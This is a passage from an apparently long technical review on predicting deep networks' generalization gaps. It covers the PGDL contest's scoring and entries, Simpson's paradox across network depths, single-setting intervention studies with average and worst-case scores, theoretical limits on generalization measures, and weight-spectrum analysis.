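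The scores look low to anyone used to R² or Kendall's τ. If a measure puts a share $a$ of the pairs in the right order in every group, and each pair counts in both directions, the formula reduces to

$$\hat I = 1 + a\log_2 a + (1-a)\log_2(1-a)$$

| Pairs in the right order | Kendall's τ | Contest score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 11.9 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 27.8 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 53.1 |
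| 95% | 0.9 | 71.4 |

The formula also gives the same value for $a$ and $1-a$. A measure that got every pair wrong would score 100, because its errors would be perfectly informative. The contest rules required larger numbers for larger gaps, but the score doesn't depend on the direction.

Jiang, Foret and colleagues describe the score as a test of whether a measure is "causally informative of generalization". The idea of taking the minimum comes from an algorithm for inferring causal graphs, which removes the link between two quantities if they become independent once others are known. But the score conditions only on the hyperparameters that the organizers varied, so another difference between networks, such as how long each one took to reach the stopping point, could still affect both the measure and the generalization gap.

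### The winning entry

Natekar and Sharma (2020), in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*, won by multiplying two numbers computed from training images. Inspired by research on human vision, they reasoned that a network should generalize better if it represents objects of the same class similarly and if these representations are robust to changes in the image.

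The first number is the Davies–Bouldin index, a standard measure of how well data fall into clusters. They ran training images through the network and recorded the activations at one layer. Each class $i$ then has a centre $m_i$, the average of its activations, and a scatter $S_i$, the typical distance of its images from that centre. With $\kappa$ classes, the index is

$$\text{DBI} = \frac{1}{\kappa}\sum_{i=1}^{\kappa}\max_{j\neq i}\frac{S_i+S_j}{\lVert m_i-m_j\rVert}$$

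If two classes have scatters of 1 and 2, the index is 3/6 = 0.5 when their centres are 6 apart and 3/3 = 1 when their centres are 3 apart. A low index means tight, well-separated classes. Rescaling a layer changes the scatters and the distances by the same factor, so the index needs no correction like the total variation used for margins. The formula takes the worst of the other classes, but Natekar and Sharma found that averaging over them usually worked better.

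The second number is the network's error on blended images. Natekar and Sharma averaged two training images of the same class, pixel by pixel, and counted how often the network misclassified the result. They adapted this from mixup, a training technique that blends any two examples along with their labels. They used only images of the same class because networks not trained with mixup would probably do badly on a blend of a cat and a truck, however well they generalized. They also expected blending to show when a network had memorized wrong labels. A network that has memorized a truck mislabeled "frog" will probably misclassify a blend of that truck and a real frog.

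As little as 1% of the training images was enough for reasonable estimates. The table gives the scores of the winning entry and of two other measures by the same team. The two other measures use margins, as Jiang and colleagues did in 2018, but replace the regression with a simple average. They measure the margins on blended images or on images with altered contrast, zoom and orientation.

| Task | Networks and images | Winning entry | Margins, blended images | Margins, altered images |
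|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (public) | VGG-like, CIFAR-10 | 0.00 | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| 2 (public) | Network in Network, SVHN | 32.05 | 47.33 | 44.60 |
| 4 (development) | Fully convolutional, CINIC-10, batch normalization | 31.79 | 43.22 | 47.22 |
| 5 (development) | Fully convolutional, CINIC-10, no batch normalization | 15.92 | 34.57 | 22.82 |
| 6 (final) | Network in Network, Oxford Flowers | 43.99 | 11.46 | 8.67 |
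| 7 (final) | Network in Network, Oxford Pets | 12.59 | 21.98 | 11.97 |
| 8 (final) | VGG-like, Fashion-MNIST | 9.24 | 1.48 | 1.28 |
| 9 (final) | Network in Network, augmented CIFAR-10 | 25.86 | 20.78 | 15.25 |

The winning entry averaged 22.9 on the four final tasks, which corresponds to ordering about 77% of pairs correctly. Its scores ranged from 44 on the flowers task to 0 on Task 1, where it gave no information about the gap for at least one choice of $O$.

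Which measure scored best also depended on the choice of tasks. On the two development tasks, the winning entry was the worst of the three, averaging 23.9 against 38.9 for margins on blended images and 35.0 for margins on altered ones. On the final tasks, the two margin measures fell to 13.9 and 9.3. Over all eight tasks, margins on blended images averaged 22.7 and the winning entry 21.4. Averaging also hides a complete failure like the one on Task 1, which is one argument for scoring measures by their worst case instead.

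Measures closer to theory did poorly when Natekar and Sharma tested several as baselines on the public tasks. A measure of weight size divided by the margin scored 1.54 on Task 1 and 5.13 on Task 2. Sharpness, which measures how easily small changes to the weights raise the training loss, scored 1.77 and 15.85.

As with margins, the score depended heavily on the choice of layer. On Task 1, the cluster index alone scored 1.76 when Natekar and Sharma computed it at the first layer and 25.22 when they computed it at the third layer from the end. They used the first layer in the contest because they considered it the safest choice for unknown architectures.

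### Perturbation response curves

The winning entry tests a network only on equal blends of two images. In *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves*, Schiff, Quanz and colleagues (2021) found pairs of networks that were about equally accurate on such blends but had very different generalization gaps. In each pair, the network with the larger gap had already lost its accuracy when the second image made up a smaller share of the blend.

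They therefore increased the second image's share in small steps, from zero to a half, and measured accuracy at every step. To turn the resulting curve into one number, they borrowed the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Rescale the share to a number $t$ between 0 and 1, let $A(t)$ be the accuracy at $t$, and let $F(t)$ be the area under the accuracy curve up to $t$. For a network that never makes a mistake, $F(t)=t$. The Gi-score measures how far the actual network falls short of this line:

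$$\text{Gi} = \frac{\int_0^1 \big(t-F(t)\big)\,dt}{\int_0^1 t\,dt}$$

If one network's accuracy drops from 100% to 50% at $t=0.5$ and another's does so at $t=0.25$, and both stay there, then both have 50% accuracy on half-and-half blends, but their Gi-scores are 0.125 and 0.281. The second network should have the larger generalization gap.

Schiff and colleagues tried many versions, blending either pixels or first-layer activations, within or between classes. The best single version, which blended pixels within a class, averaged 21.41 over the eight tasks, almost the same as the winning entry's 21.43. Combining it with accuracy on half-and-half blends raised the average to 23.62, but this combination needs all the networks of a task at once, so it can't score one network alone.

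These small gains are not strong evidence of a better measure. Schiff and colleagues could compare their versions on all eight tasks, while the contestants had to settle on their entries before seeing the final tasks. The best version also varied with the architecture. One combination scored 24.84 on the VGG-like CIFAR-10 networks, where the winning entry had scored zero, but only 1.64 on the CINIC-10 networks with batch normalization. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of why or when their scores work.

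They also trained their own networks to see whether the Gi-score could predict a different gap, between ordinary training images and test images they had rotated, shifted or recoloured. In 14 of 16 comparisons, it predicted this gap better than two simpler measures based on accuracy on altered training images. This gap was easier to predict with the Gi-score because the researchers could compute the score using the same kind of alteration they later applied to the test images.

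### Synthetic test sets

On most of the contest tasks, a test set of artificial images predicted generalization much better than any of these measures. Zhang, Gupta and colleagues, whose method had already beaten margins on DEMOGEN, trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on each task's training images. They predicted a classifier's gap by subtracting its accuracy on the GAN's images from its accuracy on the training images. They did not tune the GAN for any task. They left out Tasks 6 and 7 because the small, uneven sets of flowers and pets made a GAN hard to train.

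| Task | Winning entry | Runner-up | Third place | Gi-score, best version | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 52.59 | 6.07 | 0.84 | 62.62 |
| 2 | 32.05 | 20.62 | 6.44 | 41.75 | 34.72 |
| 4 | 31.79 | 57.81 | 15.42 | 22.97 | 52.80 |
| 5 | 15.92 | 24.89 | 10.66 | 11.46 | 53.56 |
| 8 | 9.24 | 13.79 | 16.23 | 5.10 | 30.25 |
| 9 | 25.86 | 11.30 | 2.28 | 30.54 | 33.51 |
| Average of these six | 19.1 | 30.2 | 9.5 | 18.8 | 44.6 |

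(Zhang, Gupta and colleagues credit the winning entry with 25.22 and 22.19 on Tasks 1 and 2. In Natekar and Sharma's own results, these are the scores of the cluster index alone, tuned for those tasks.)

The runner-up's program measured how well a network performs on training images after changes such as cropping and recolouring. It had a higher average score than the winner across these six tasks, but only because of the public and development tasks, which did not count toward the final ranking. On Tasks 8 and 9, the two final tasks in the table, the winner averaged 17.6 and the runner-up 12.5. The runner-up's lowest score was on Task 9, whose networks had been trained on augmented images. Mouton notes that such training complicates measures of this kind, because the altered images may no longer be new to the network.

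Zhang, Gupta and colleagues also tested the GAN on a more varied pool of classifiers, including VGG networks, ResNets, DenseNets and MobileNets. They used each classifier's accuracy on the artificial images as its predicted test accuracy, without fitting anything. On CIFAR-10, R² was 0.80 and τ was 0.85. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, they were 0.92 and 0.80. The method used no classifier's test accuracy, so every architecture in the pool was in effect held out, but it does need a new GAN for every dataset.

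This success is surprising because GANs tend to produce less varied images than the ones they train on. Zhang, Gupta and colleagues compared the artificial, training and test images using the mean and covariance of each class's activations inside the classifiers. In well-trained classifiers, the artificial images were closer to the test images than to the training images, although the GAN was not trained on the test images. They know of no theory that fully explains this.

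As on DEMOGEN, the GAN predicts well but does not explain what makes a classifier generalize. Several other successful methods on the contest data similarly measure mostly how a network behaves on imitations of new examples, though they use cruder ones, made by blending, cropping and recolouring images.

### Topological summaries

Ballester and colleagues looked inside the networks instead, at which units respond to images in similar ways. They ran 2,000 training images through each network and defined the distance between units $u$ and $v$ as

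$$d(u,v) = 1-\lvert\operatorname{corr}(u,v)\rvert$$

where the correlation is between the two units' activations over the images. Units that always rise and fall together are at distance 0, and unrelated units are at distance 1.

Ballester and colleagues then connected all units closer than a threshold and raised the threshold from zero. At first the units form many separate groups. As the threshold rises, groups merge, and closed loops of connected units appear and later fill in. Topological data analysis records the thresholds at which each group or loop appears (its birth) and disappears (its death). The computation is slow, so they repeatedly sampled 3,000 units from each network and combined the results.

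Their features were mainly the averages and standard deviations of these births and deaths. They fitted a linear regression from the features to the gap, so their predictor was trained, unlike the contest entries. They used only Tasks 1 and 2. For each task, they fitted the regression on half of the networks, scored it on the other half, and repeated this with different splits. For comparison, they also fitted regressions that used the top three teams' measures as features.

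| Features | R², Task 1 | R², Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Topological summaries | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Winning entry | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| Runner-up | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Third place | 0.45 | 0.72 |

The topological predictor came second on both tasks, but with a different set of features on each. Ballester and colleagues picked each set as the best of many.

Ballester and colleagues suggest that weaker correlations between units mean a network has learned more varied features and should generalize better. But when they plotted the summaries, the networks formed clear clusters by depth. Depth strongly affects the gap in these tasks, so a regression could reach a high R² by inferring depth from the summaries. The contest's score accounts for this, but R² does not, and the two can differ widely. On Task 2, the winning entry has an R² of 0.95 but a contest score of 32, which corresponds to ordering roughly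 82% of pairs correctly. Ballester and colleagues also report that, among networks with the same number of convolutions, later and more uniform deaths still went with better performance. This is better evidence for their explanation than the R² values, but they show it only in plots.

Florindo and Misturini (2026) present a more recent geometric measure in *Fourier fractal dimension to predict the generalization of deep neural networks*, but it can't be compared with these results because they trained their own networks on CIFAR-10, SVHN and MNIST. Their measure also needs a record of how the weights change during training, and the contest supplied only the final weights. They report τ values of 0.680, 0.672 and 0.551 and describe these as the highest on all three datasets, but their own results include an older measure with 0.676 on SVHN.

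### Simpson's paradox in the contest data

Depth can do more than inflate a measure's apparent success. It can also reverse the relation between a measure and accuracy. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every subgroup disappears or reverses when the subgroups are pooled. Take a measure that should be smaller for better networks, and six invented networks:

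| Layers | Measure | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 72 |
| 6 | 3 | 70 |
| 9 | 4 | 82 |
| 9 | 5 | 80 |
| 12 | 6 | 92 |
| 12 | 7 | 90 |

At each depth, the network with the smaller measure is more accurate, so all three pairs of equal depth are in the right order. But deeper networks have both a larger measure and higher accuracy, so all twelve pairs of unequal depth are in the wrong order. So τ is 1 within each depth but (3 − 12)/15 = −0.6 over all six networks.

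Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, found this pattern in Task 2. They studied two measures computed from the weights alone. One was the spectral norm (the largest factor by which a layer can stretch its input), averaged over the layers on a logarithmic scale. Classical bounds suggest that it should be smaller in better networks. The other was an exponent, α, that describes the tail of each layer's weight spectrum. According to a theory of heavy-tailed spectra, α should also be smaller in better networks.

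Martin and Mahoney divided the Task 2 networks into four groups, each with networks of the same depth. In every group, networks with a smaller α tended to be more accurate, as the theory predicts, with τ between −0.25 and −0.87, but the trend reversed when all 54 networks were pooled. The spectral norm agreed with the classical bounds over the pooled networks, but within the groups it tended to be larger in more accurate networks, with τ between 0.01 and 0.60. On Task 1, α behaved as predicted both within the groups and overall, and the spectral norm contradicted the bounds in both cases.

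Someone had raised the paradox during the contest. In a September 2020 post in *Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning Forum*, rjohnson0186 (2020) quoted and endorsed an organizer's argument that it could not occur because the organizers had set the hyperparameters themselves and represented every value equally. This argument is sound for the effect of one hyperparameter on the gap. In a balanced design, deep networks aren't trained with larger batches than shallow ones, so the effects of depth and batch size don't get mixed up. But spectral norms and values of α result from training instead of being set directly, and depth can influence them as well as the gap, however balanced the design is.

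Conditioning on depth separates the two trends, but the contest's score then reduces them to one number. For the six invented networks, $\hat I$ is 1 when $O$ contains depth, because the measure orders every pair within a group correctly. When $O$ is empty, 20% of the pairs are in the right order, which gives the same 0.278 as 80% would. The score is the smaller value, about 28. That number alone doesn't show that the measure is perfect at a fixed depth and mostly wrong across depths. Martin and Mahoney looked at each group separately instead of using the contest's score.

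They suggest that the spectral norm reflects large changes to the architecture, such as depth, while α reflects finer settings such as batch size and dropout. A weighted average of the two removed the reversal on Task 2, and they think this is probably why the combination had worked on published networks. On Task 1, however, they report that the combination's τ with accuracy was between −0.06 and 0.10 in five of the six groups, so it hardly ranked the networks in those groups.

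Martin and Mahoney also found that training accuracy was still correlated with test accuracy, although the organizers' stopping rule had removed the networks that failed to train and the rest were all close to 100%. In most groups of Task 1, networks that fitted the training images slightly better did worse on the test images. The relation was strongest in the deepest group, with an R² of 0.78. One plausible reason is that dropout makes it harder to fit the last few training images but improves generalization.

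Whether the pooled trend or the trend within groups is the right one to use depends on the decision being made. Someone deciding how deep to make a network needs a measure that works across depths, while someone adjusting dropout in a network of fixed depth needs one that works among networks of that depth. On Task 2, α would help with adjusting dropout but would mislead someone choosing a depth.

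## Experiments that change one training setting at a time

Depth distorted the contest's rankings because it affected both the measures and the networks' accuracy. The same problem can arise in any pool of networks that differ in many settings. A more controlled approach, called an intervention, is to train two networks on the same data with only one setting changed, such as weight decay. Repeating the training with several random seeds averages out chance, so any remaining difference between their generalization gaps can be attributed to weight decay.

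An intervention shows how a setting affects the gap and a measure, but not whether the measure affects the gap. Suppose more dropout lowers both a network's sharpness (its sensitivity to small weight changes) and its gap. The lower sharpness may have reduced the gap, or dropout may have reduced each separately. Researchers can't easily settle this by setting the sharpness directly, because it results from training, but they can change many settings in turn. A measure that only moves along with dropout will probably fail to track the gap when someone changes depth or batch size, while a measure of something that controls the gap should track it through all these changes. Success across many interventions is therefore better evidence of a cause than a high R² over a pool of networks, though it isn't proof.

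### Rankings averaged over single changes

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested more than 40 measures by comparing networks that differed in only one training setting. They varied seven settings, with three values each, and trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for each of the 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. Repeats and a further set on SVHN brought the total to over 10,000 networks.

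Training stopped when the cross-entropy loss on the training data reached 0.01. If training had instead stopped after a fixed number of epochs, some networks would have fitted the training data more closely than others, and the training loss alone could have predicted the generalization gap. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues criticized the DEMOGEN margin study for lacking such a common stopping point and for not varying depth.

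To score a measure on dropout, they took three networks that differed only in dropout and computed Kendall's τ between the measure and the gap. They averaged this τ over all 3⁶ = 729 combinations of the other six settings to get $\psi_{\text{dropout}}$. The final score is the mean over the seven settings:

$$\Psi = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{i=1}^{7}\psi_i$$

Ψ uses only the pairs of networks that differ in a single setting, about 15,000 of the 2.4 million possible pairs. A measure that identified depth perfectly and otherwise guessed would have a τ of 0.362 over all pairs but a Ψ of only 0.11.

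The table gives ψ for each setting, Ψ, and the ordinary τ over all pairs, for some of the measures.

| Measure | Batch size | Dropout | Learning rate | Depth | Optimizer | Weight decay | Width | Ψ | τ, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.91 | 0 | 0 | −0.17 | −0.15 | −0.18 |
| Spectral bound | −0.26 | −0.76 | −0.67 | −0.91 | −0.13 | −0.07 | −0.24 | −0.43 | −0.54 |
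| Distance from starting weights | −0.32 | −0.83 | −0.72 | 0.53 | −0.21 | −0.67 | −0.17 | −0.34 | −0.26 |
| Inverse output margin | 0.31 | −0.59 | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.22 | −0.21 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Path norm | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Gradient noise at end of training | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.53 | −0.08 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.56 | −0.09 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
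| Sharpness, scaled to weights | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| True gap plus noise | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Rule of thumb | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.91 | −0.06 | 0.74 | 0.17 | – | – |

The best measure was a version of sharpness based on how large the worst-case change to the weights, scaled to the size of each weight, can be before training error exceeds 10%. A smaller limit means a sharper network. PAC-Bayes bounds, which include Dziugaite and Roy's bound for randomized networks, use random changes to the weights instead of the worst one. The path norm is the square root of a sum over every path from input to output, where each path contributes the product of its squared weights.

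Many measures of weight size ranked networks backwards. The spectral bound, which mainly multiplies the largest stretch factors of the layers, was wrong more often than right for every setting. It increased with depth, although deeper networks generalized better in these experiments. More dropout tended to increase the norms while reducing the generalization gap. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues also computed the conditional mutual information score that the contest later adopted. Sharpness scored 5.4 on the contest's scale of 0 to 100. The spectral bound scored 3.6, above the path norm's 2.4, because the score ignores whether a measure rises or falls with the gap.

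The row "true gap plus noise" gives a baseline for these numbers, obtained by ranking networks by their real gap after adding random errors of typically 2 percentage points. Measuring a test error near 20% on 400 images gives random errors of about that size. Sharpness ranked networks that differed in one setting slightly better than this baseline, but it did much worse over all pairs, where the gaps differ more.

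Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues also tested common beliefs about each setting, such as that more dropout gives a smaller gap, and the last row of the table shows the results. For dropout, this belief had a τ of 0.97, while sharpness had 0.15. A predictor that applied all seven beliefs, without looking at the trained network, would have a Ψ of 0.59 (the mean of the row), higher than any measure in the table. So a measure, or a trained predictor, can score well even on Ψ by detecting which settings someone used. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues call their score only a small step towards capturing causes.

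### Scoring by the worst case

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, accepted the idea of single changes but objected to the averaging. They call a pair of configurations that differ in one setting an environment. An example is a change from two blocks of layers to three, with a given width, learning rate, dataset and training-set size. In environment $e$, the sign-error of a measure is the share of pairs of runs that it puts in the wrong order. The robust sign-error is the largest value over all environments:

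$$\text{robust sign-error} = \max_{e}\, \text{SE}(e)$$

Apart from ties, sign-error is (1 − τ)/2, so a Ψ of 0.52 corresponds to an average sign-error of 24%. Averages and maxima can rank measures in opposite orders, as in this invented case with ten environments:

| | Nine environments | Tenth environment | Average error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure A | 5% | 100% | 14.5% | 100% |
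| Measure B | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Measure A's average error is (9 × 5 + 100)/10 = 14.5%, less than half of measure B's, but its robust error is higher than that of random guessing.

Dziugaite and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with five learning rates, five depths, five widths and four training-set sizes. They trained each of these 1,000 configurations with ten seeds, and 300 of the 10,000 runs failed to reach the required training loss. They compared 24 measures on over 1.6 million pairs of runs. They dropped pairs whose order might be due to chance in the test set, which with 10,000 test images meant pairs whose measured gaps differ by less than about 2 points.

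Each of the 24 measures put every pair in the wrong order in at least one environment, so none had a lower robust sign-error than a coin flip. The measures failed more often for some training settings than for others.

Most measures correctly predicted the effect of training-set size, partly because Dziugaite and colleagues divided the quantities inside the measures by the number of training examples, and the generalization gap also generally shrinks with more data. A measure can still rise with more data if the quantity being divided grows fast enough. Some products of layer norms did so, mostly in shallow, narrow networks. Nagarajan and Kolter had found a similar flaw in 2019 with an analysis designed for the purpose, while Dziugaite and colleagues found it automatically by searching for the worst environment.

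The effect of depth was much harder to predict. Every measure had a robust sign-error of 100%, and many failed in most depth environments. One PAC-Bayes measure predicted the effect of going from three to four blocks well but failed completely from four to five. Nearly all its failures were on CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted badly. On SVHN alone, the path norm made no errors on depth, and another PAC-Bayes measure failed noticeably in only ten depth environments, all with very wide networks, low learning rates and 6,250 training images.

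Width had so little effect on the generalization gap that only 328 of 4,000 environments were left after the noise filter. Even in those 328, all the measures had robust sign-errors close to 100%. A study without such a filter would have counted thousands of comparisons with hardly any difference to predict.

When the learning rate changed, measures that use norms did better than the others in the study by Dziugaite and colleagues. This conflicts with the earlier study by Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, where sharpness did well and several norms did badly. One possible reason is that the studies' training settings barely overlap. Dziugaite and colleagues trained only with SGD with momentum, at learning rates from 0.001 to 0.01, and without dropout or weight decay. For the same optimizer, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues used rates from 0.01 to 0.1. A measure may therefore do well over only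 part of the range of learning rates.

### Average or worst case?

Dziugaite and colleagues argue that a theory of generalization should give reasonable predictions across the whole range it covers, so one clear failure matters however good the average is. For example, measure A fails completely in one environment, which its average of 14.5% doesn't show. A failure also gives researchers specific networks to study.

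The worst-case sign-error, however, depends on a single environment out of thousands, and adding environments can raise it but never lower it. When all 24 measures score 100%, it can't distinguish the path norm from the spectral bound. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore also report the average and the 90th percentile of the sign-errors. Someone choosing among ordinary settings may reasonably prefer a measure that is usually right to one that is mediocre in all of them.

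The result also depends on how finely one divides the environments. In another analysis, Dziugaite and colleagues grouped all changes from, for example, two to three blocks into one environment, regardless of the other settings. The worst sign-error of some measures then fell well below 100%, because failures in a few configurations were averaged with better results in others.

A theory doesn't have to hold under every possible change, either. Dziugaite and colleagues use support vector machines to show that a valid bound can rely on a quantity that tracks the error only because of how training works. Changing that quantity after training would break the relation, but the bound could still be useful for networks trained in the usual way. Dziugaite and colleagues ask for robustness only over a carefully chosen family of environments. On this view, the failures on depth count heavily against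 a theory that is supposed to explain why deeper networks generalize better, but not against one that covers only networks of a fixed depth.

The worst case seems the better starting point for judging explanations, provided the failures are listed with the score. A robust error of 100% can mean that a measure failed in one environment or in most of them.

### A limit on estimates from the training set

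Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, prove a limit on formulas that estimate a network's true error from its training set and the trained network alone. No such formula can be accurate for all training algorithms and all data if the networks are overparameterized, meaning roughly that they could fit the training set in many different ways.

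Take 100 images and a network large enough to fit any labeling of them. Someone trains it on 50 of the images, and it labels all 50 correctly. Its answers on the other 50 may all be right, in which case its error over the 100 images is zero. But if the labels of those 50 images have no relation to its answers, it gets about half of them wrong in a two-class task, and its error is 25%. The training set and the network are the same in both cases, so the formula must give the same estimate. The best compromise is 12.5%, which is 12.5 points off either way. For $d$ images and $n$ training examples, with $n$ at most $d/2$, the general limit is about

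$$\frac{d-n}{4d}$$

Knowing the training algorithm helps in estimating error, because some algorithms favour certain labelings. But Gastpar and colleagues prove that if an algorithm learns certain kinds of problems well, no formula can estimate its error accurately on every problem. In one family of tasks with 11 classes, the error is always either zero or about 91%. Even with full knowledge of the algorithm, an estimate comes within 45 percentage points of the true error at most about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for choosing between the two values at random.

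These theorems don't show that any particular bound is loose for an ordinary network trained on photographs. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers may not think accuracy on all possible data is important. The theorems also concern numerical estimates, so a bound that is far too high for every network could still rank the networks correctly.

But the first theorem also applies to trained predictors that read only the training set and the network. Once its coefficients are fitted, such a predictor is a formula like any other. It can be accurate only because real data and ordinary training are more regular than the theorem allows for. Gastpar and colleagues recommend specifying which data or algorithms a proposed bound is for, and the same advice applies to predictors.

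### Newer sweeps

Dziugaite and colleagues discarded pairs of runs with nearly equal gaps. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, looked at exactly such pairs, on the grounds that a good measure should hardly change when the error doesn't. Their instability score is the median of

$$\lvert \ln C_r - \ln C_s \rvert$$

over pairs of runs $r$ and $s$ whose test errors are within, for example, 1 point of each other, where $C$ is the measure. A score of 0.69 means that the measure typically differs by a factor of two between such runs. Path norms and the standard PAC-Bayes measures had high scores.

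The path norm was especially erratic in 50-layer ResNets trained on Fashion-MNIST. With SGD at a learning rate of 0.01, it started near 10⁵ for small training sets and fell steadily as they grew. With the Adam optimizer at the same rate, it was near 0.1 and did not fall steadily. Reducing Adam's learning rate to 0.001 raised it to between 10⁵ and 10⁶. These changes barely affected the test error.

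Optimizers influence which function a network learns, so one could object that a measure should respond to them. Zhang and Louis agree, but only where a change of optimizer affects the network's predictions. They also point out that stability isn't enough, since the number of weights has a perfect instability score of zero but is a poor guide to generalization. They prefer a bound that estimates how likely an architecture with random weights is to fit the training data. The bound tracks the difficulty of datasets well, but it ignores the optimizer and learning rate by design, so it can't rank two networks that differ only in those.

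*Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues, 2026) uses both Ψ and sign-errors to study a different gap, the one between accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 training images and accuracy on corrupted or perturbed test images. For one of its three architectures, it breaks down the errors on corrupted images by training setting. Many measures did no better than chance on average when the learning rate changed, but were much more reliable when weight decay changed.

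They also used each measure to pick one network from each of 26 sets. On a scale from 0 (the network with the smallest gap) to 1 (the network with the largest), the networks picked by the best sharpness measure averaged 0.13, those picked by accuracy on held-out clean images averaged 0.18, and random picks averaged 0.39. The uncertainty ranges of the first two overlap, so sharpness had no clear advantage over a validation set. A small gap doesn't guarantee high accuracy on the corrupted images.

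The success of sharpness may not extend to language models. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) describes training GPT-2, an early language model, on grids of learning rates and batch sizes, with weight decay as a third setting for the AdamW optimizer. Sharpness did not reliably predict the generalization gap, and under AdamW its correlation with the gap was strongly negative. But these correlations cover whole grids, so they don't isolate the effect of any one setting.

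In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues varied learning rate and weight decay within each of several architectures. They predicted how well a network's features transfer to new classes, rather than the generalization gap. In five architectures, a measure of how many dimensions each class occupies in the last hidden layer correlated strongly with transfer accuracy (0.68 to 0.95).

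### Have trained predictors faced this test?

Nearly all the measures in these experiments are fixed formulas. One weakness of the earlier margin study, according to Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, was that some of its measures needed coefficients learned from a collection of networks.

The closest thing to a trained predictor scored by its worst case is a second experiment by Dziugaite and colleagues. For each measure $C$, they fitted a straight line to predict the gap $g$, choosing the coefficients that minimize the error in the worst environment:

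$$\min_{a\ge 0,\;b}\;\max_{e}\;\mathbb{E}_{e}\big[(aC+b-g)^2\big]$$

Here an environment is one of the 1,000 configurations, with its ten seeds. The average errors were very similar across measures, but the worst-case errors differed more. Many measures had a smaller worst-case error than a line with $a=0$, which predicts the same gap for every network. Path norms and PAC-Bayes measures based on flatness, the opposite of sharpness, were among the best. So some measures help predict the size of the gap across all the configurations. But Dziugaite and colleagues fitted and scored each line on the same configurations, so the result doesn't show how well the lines would predict the gap on new ones.

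Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, fitted a slightly larger formula,

$$\text{gap} = \beta_0 + \beta_S S + \beta_C C$$

where $S$ is a measure of sharpness and $C$ one of complexity, such as a norm. Here the gap is the difference in loss, not accuracy. They fitted the formula to collections of networks from hyperparameter sweeps and report high R² values in many of them, especially when they measured sharpness with larger changes to the weights. They also counted contradictions: pairs in which one network is lower on both measures but has the larger gap. This check needs no fitted coefficients, but it ignores every pair in which the two measures disagree. Both tests use pooled networks, so neither isolates single changes.

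None of these studies tested the margin signature, the 56 weight statistics or the neural networks that read weights, so it is unknown whether those predictors can predict the effect of changing one setting. The contest's balanced collections are more promising for testing this than the Small CNN Zoo, where few networks differ in only one hyperparameter because the hyperparameters were chosen at random.

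The test would also have to hold out a training setting. The rules of thumb would reach a Ψ of 0.59, so a regression could do well by inferring dropout from the weights and applying what it had learned about dropout from other networks. A stricter test would fit the predictor only on networks trained without dropout, then use it to rank networks that differ only in dropout.

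## Studies of publicly released models

The experiments on single settings required training thousands of small networks. Nobody can afford that for the largest models, so some researchers study models that other people have trained and released. These are closer to the models people use, but the researchers can't choose how the models differ from one another. Some of these studies predict a model's quality from its weights alone, mostly for image classifiers. The rest fit regressions across language models, using their size, training data, design or scores on other tests.

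### The spectrum of a weight matrix

Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, had in mind someone who downloads a trained network but has neither its training data nor a test set. Their measures start from the weight matrix $W$ of one layer, with $N$ rows and $M$ columns. From it they compute

$$X = \frac{1}{N}W^{\top}W$$

and the $M$ eigenvalues of $X$. Each eigenvalue describes how strongly the layer stretches its input in one direction, and the histogram of all of them is the layer's spectrum.

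*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes the usual baseline, a matrix of independent random numbers. Its spectrum follows a known curve, the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which has a sharp upper edge. If the matrix is large and square and its entries have variance 1, almost no eigenvalue exceeds 4. Untrained layers look like this. Training usually adds a long tail of larger eigenvalues, which often roughly follows a power law:

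$$\rho(\lambda) \propto \lambda^{-\alpha}$$

Here $\rho(\lambda)$ is the density of eigenvalues near $\lambda$. Doubling $\lambda$ divides the density by 4 if $\alpha = 2$ and by 16 if $\alpha = 4$, so a smaller exponent means a heavier tail. The open-source tool WeightWatcher estimates $\alpha$ for every layer and chooses the starting point of the tail that gives the closest fit. Martin and colleagues consider the estimates good when $\alpha$ is between 2 and 4 and imprecise otherwise, especially when $\alpha$ is large.

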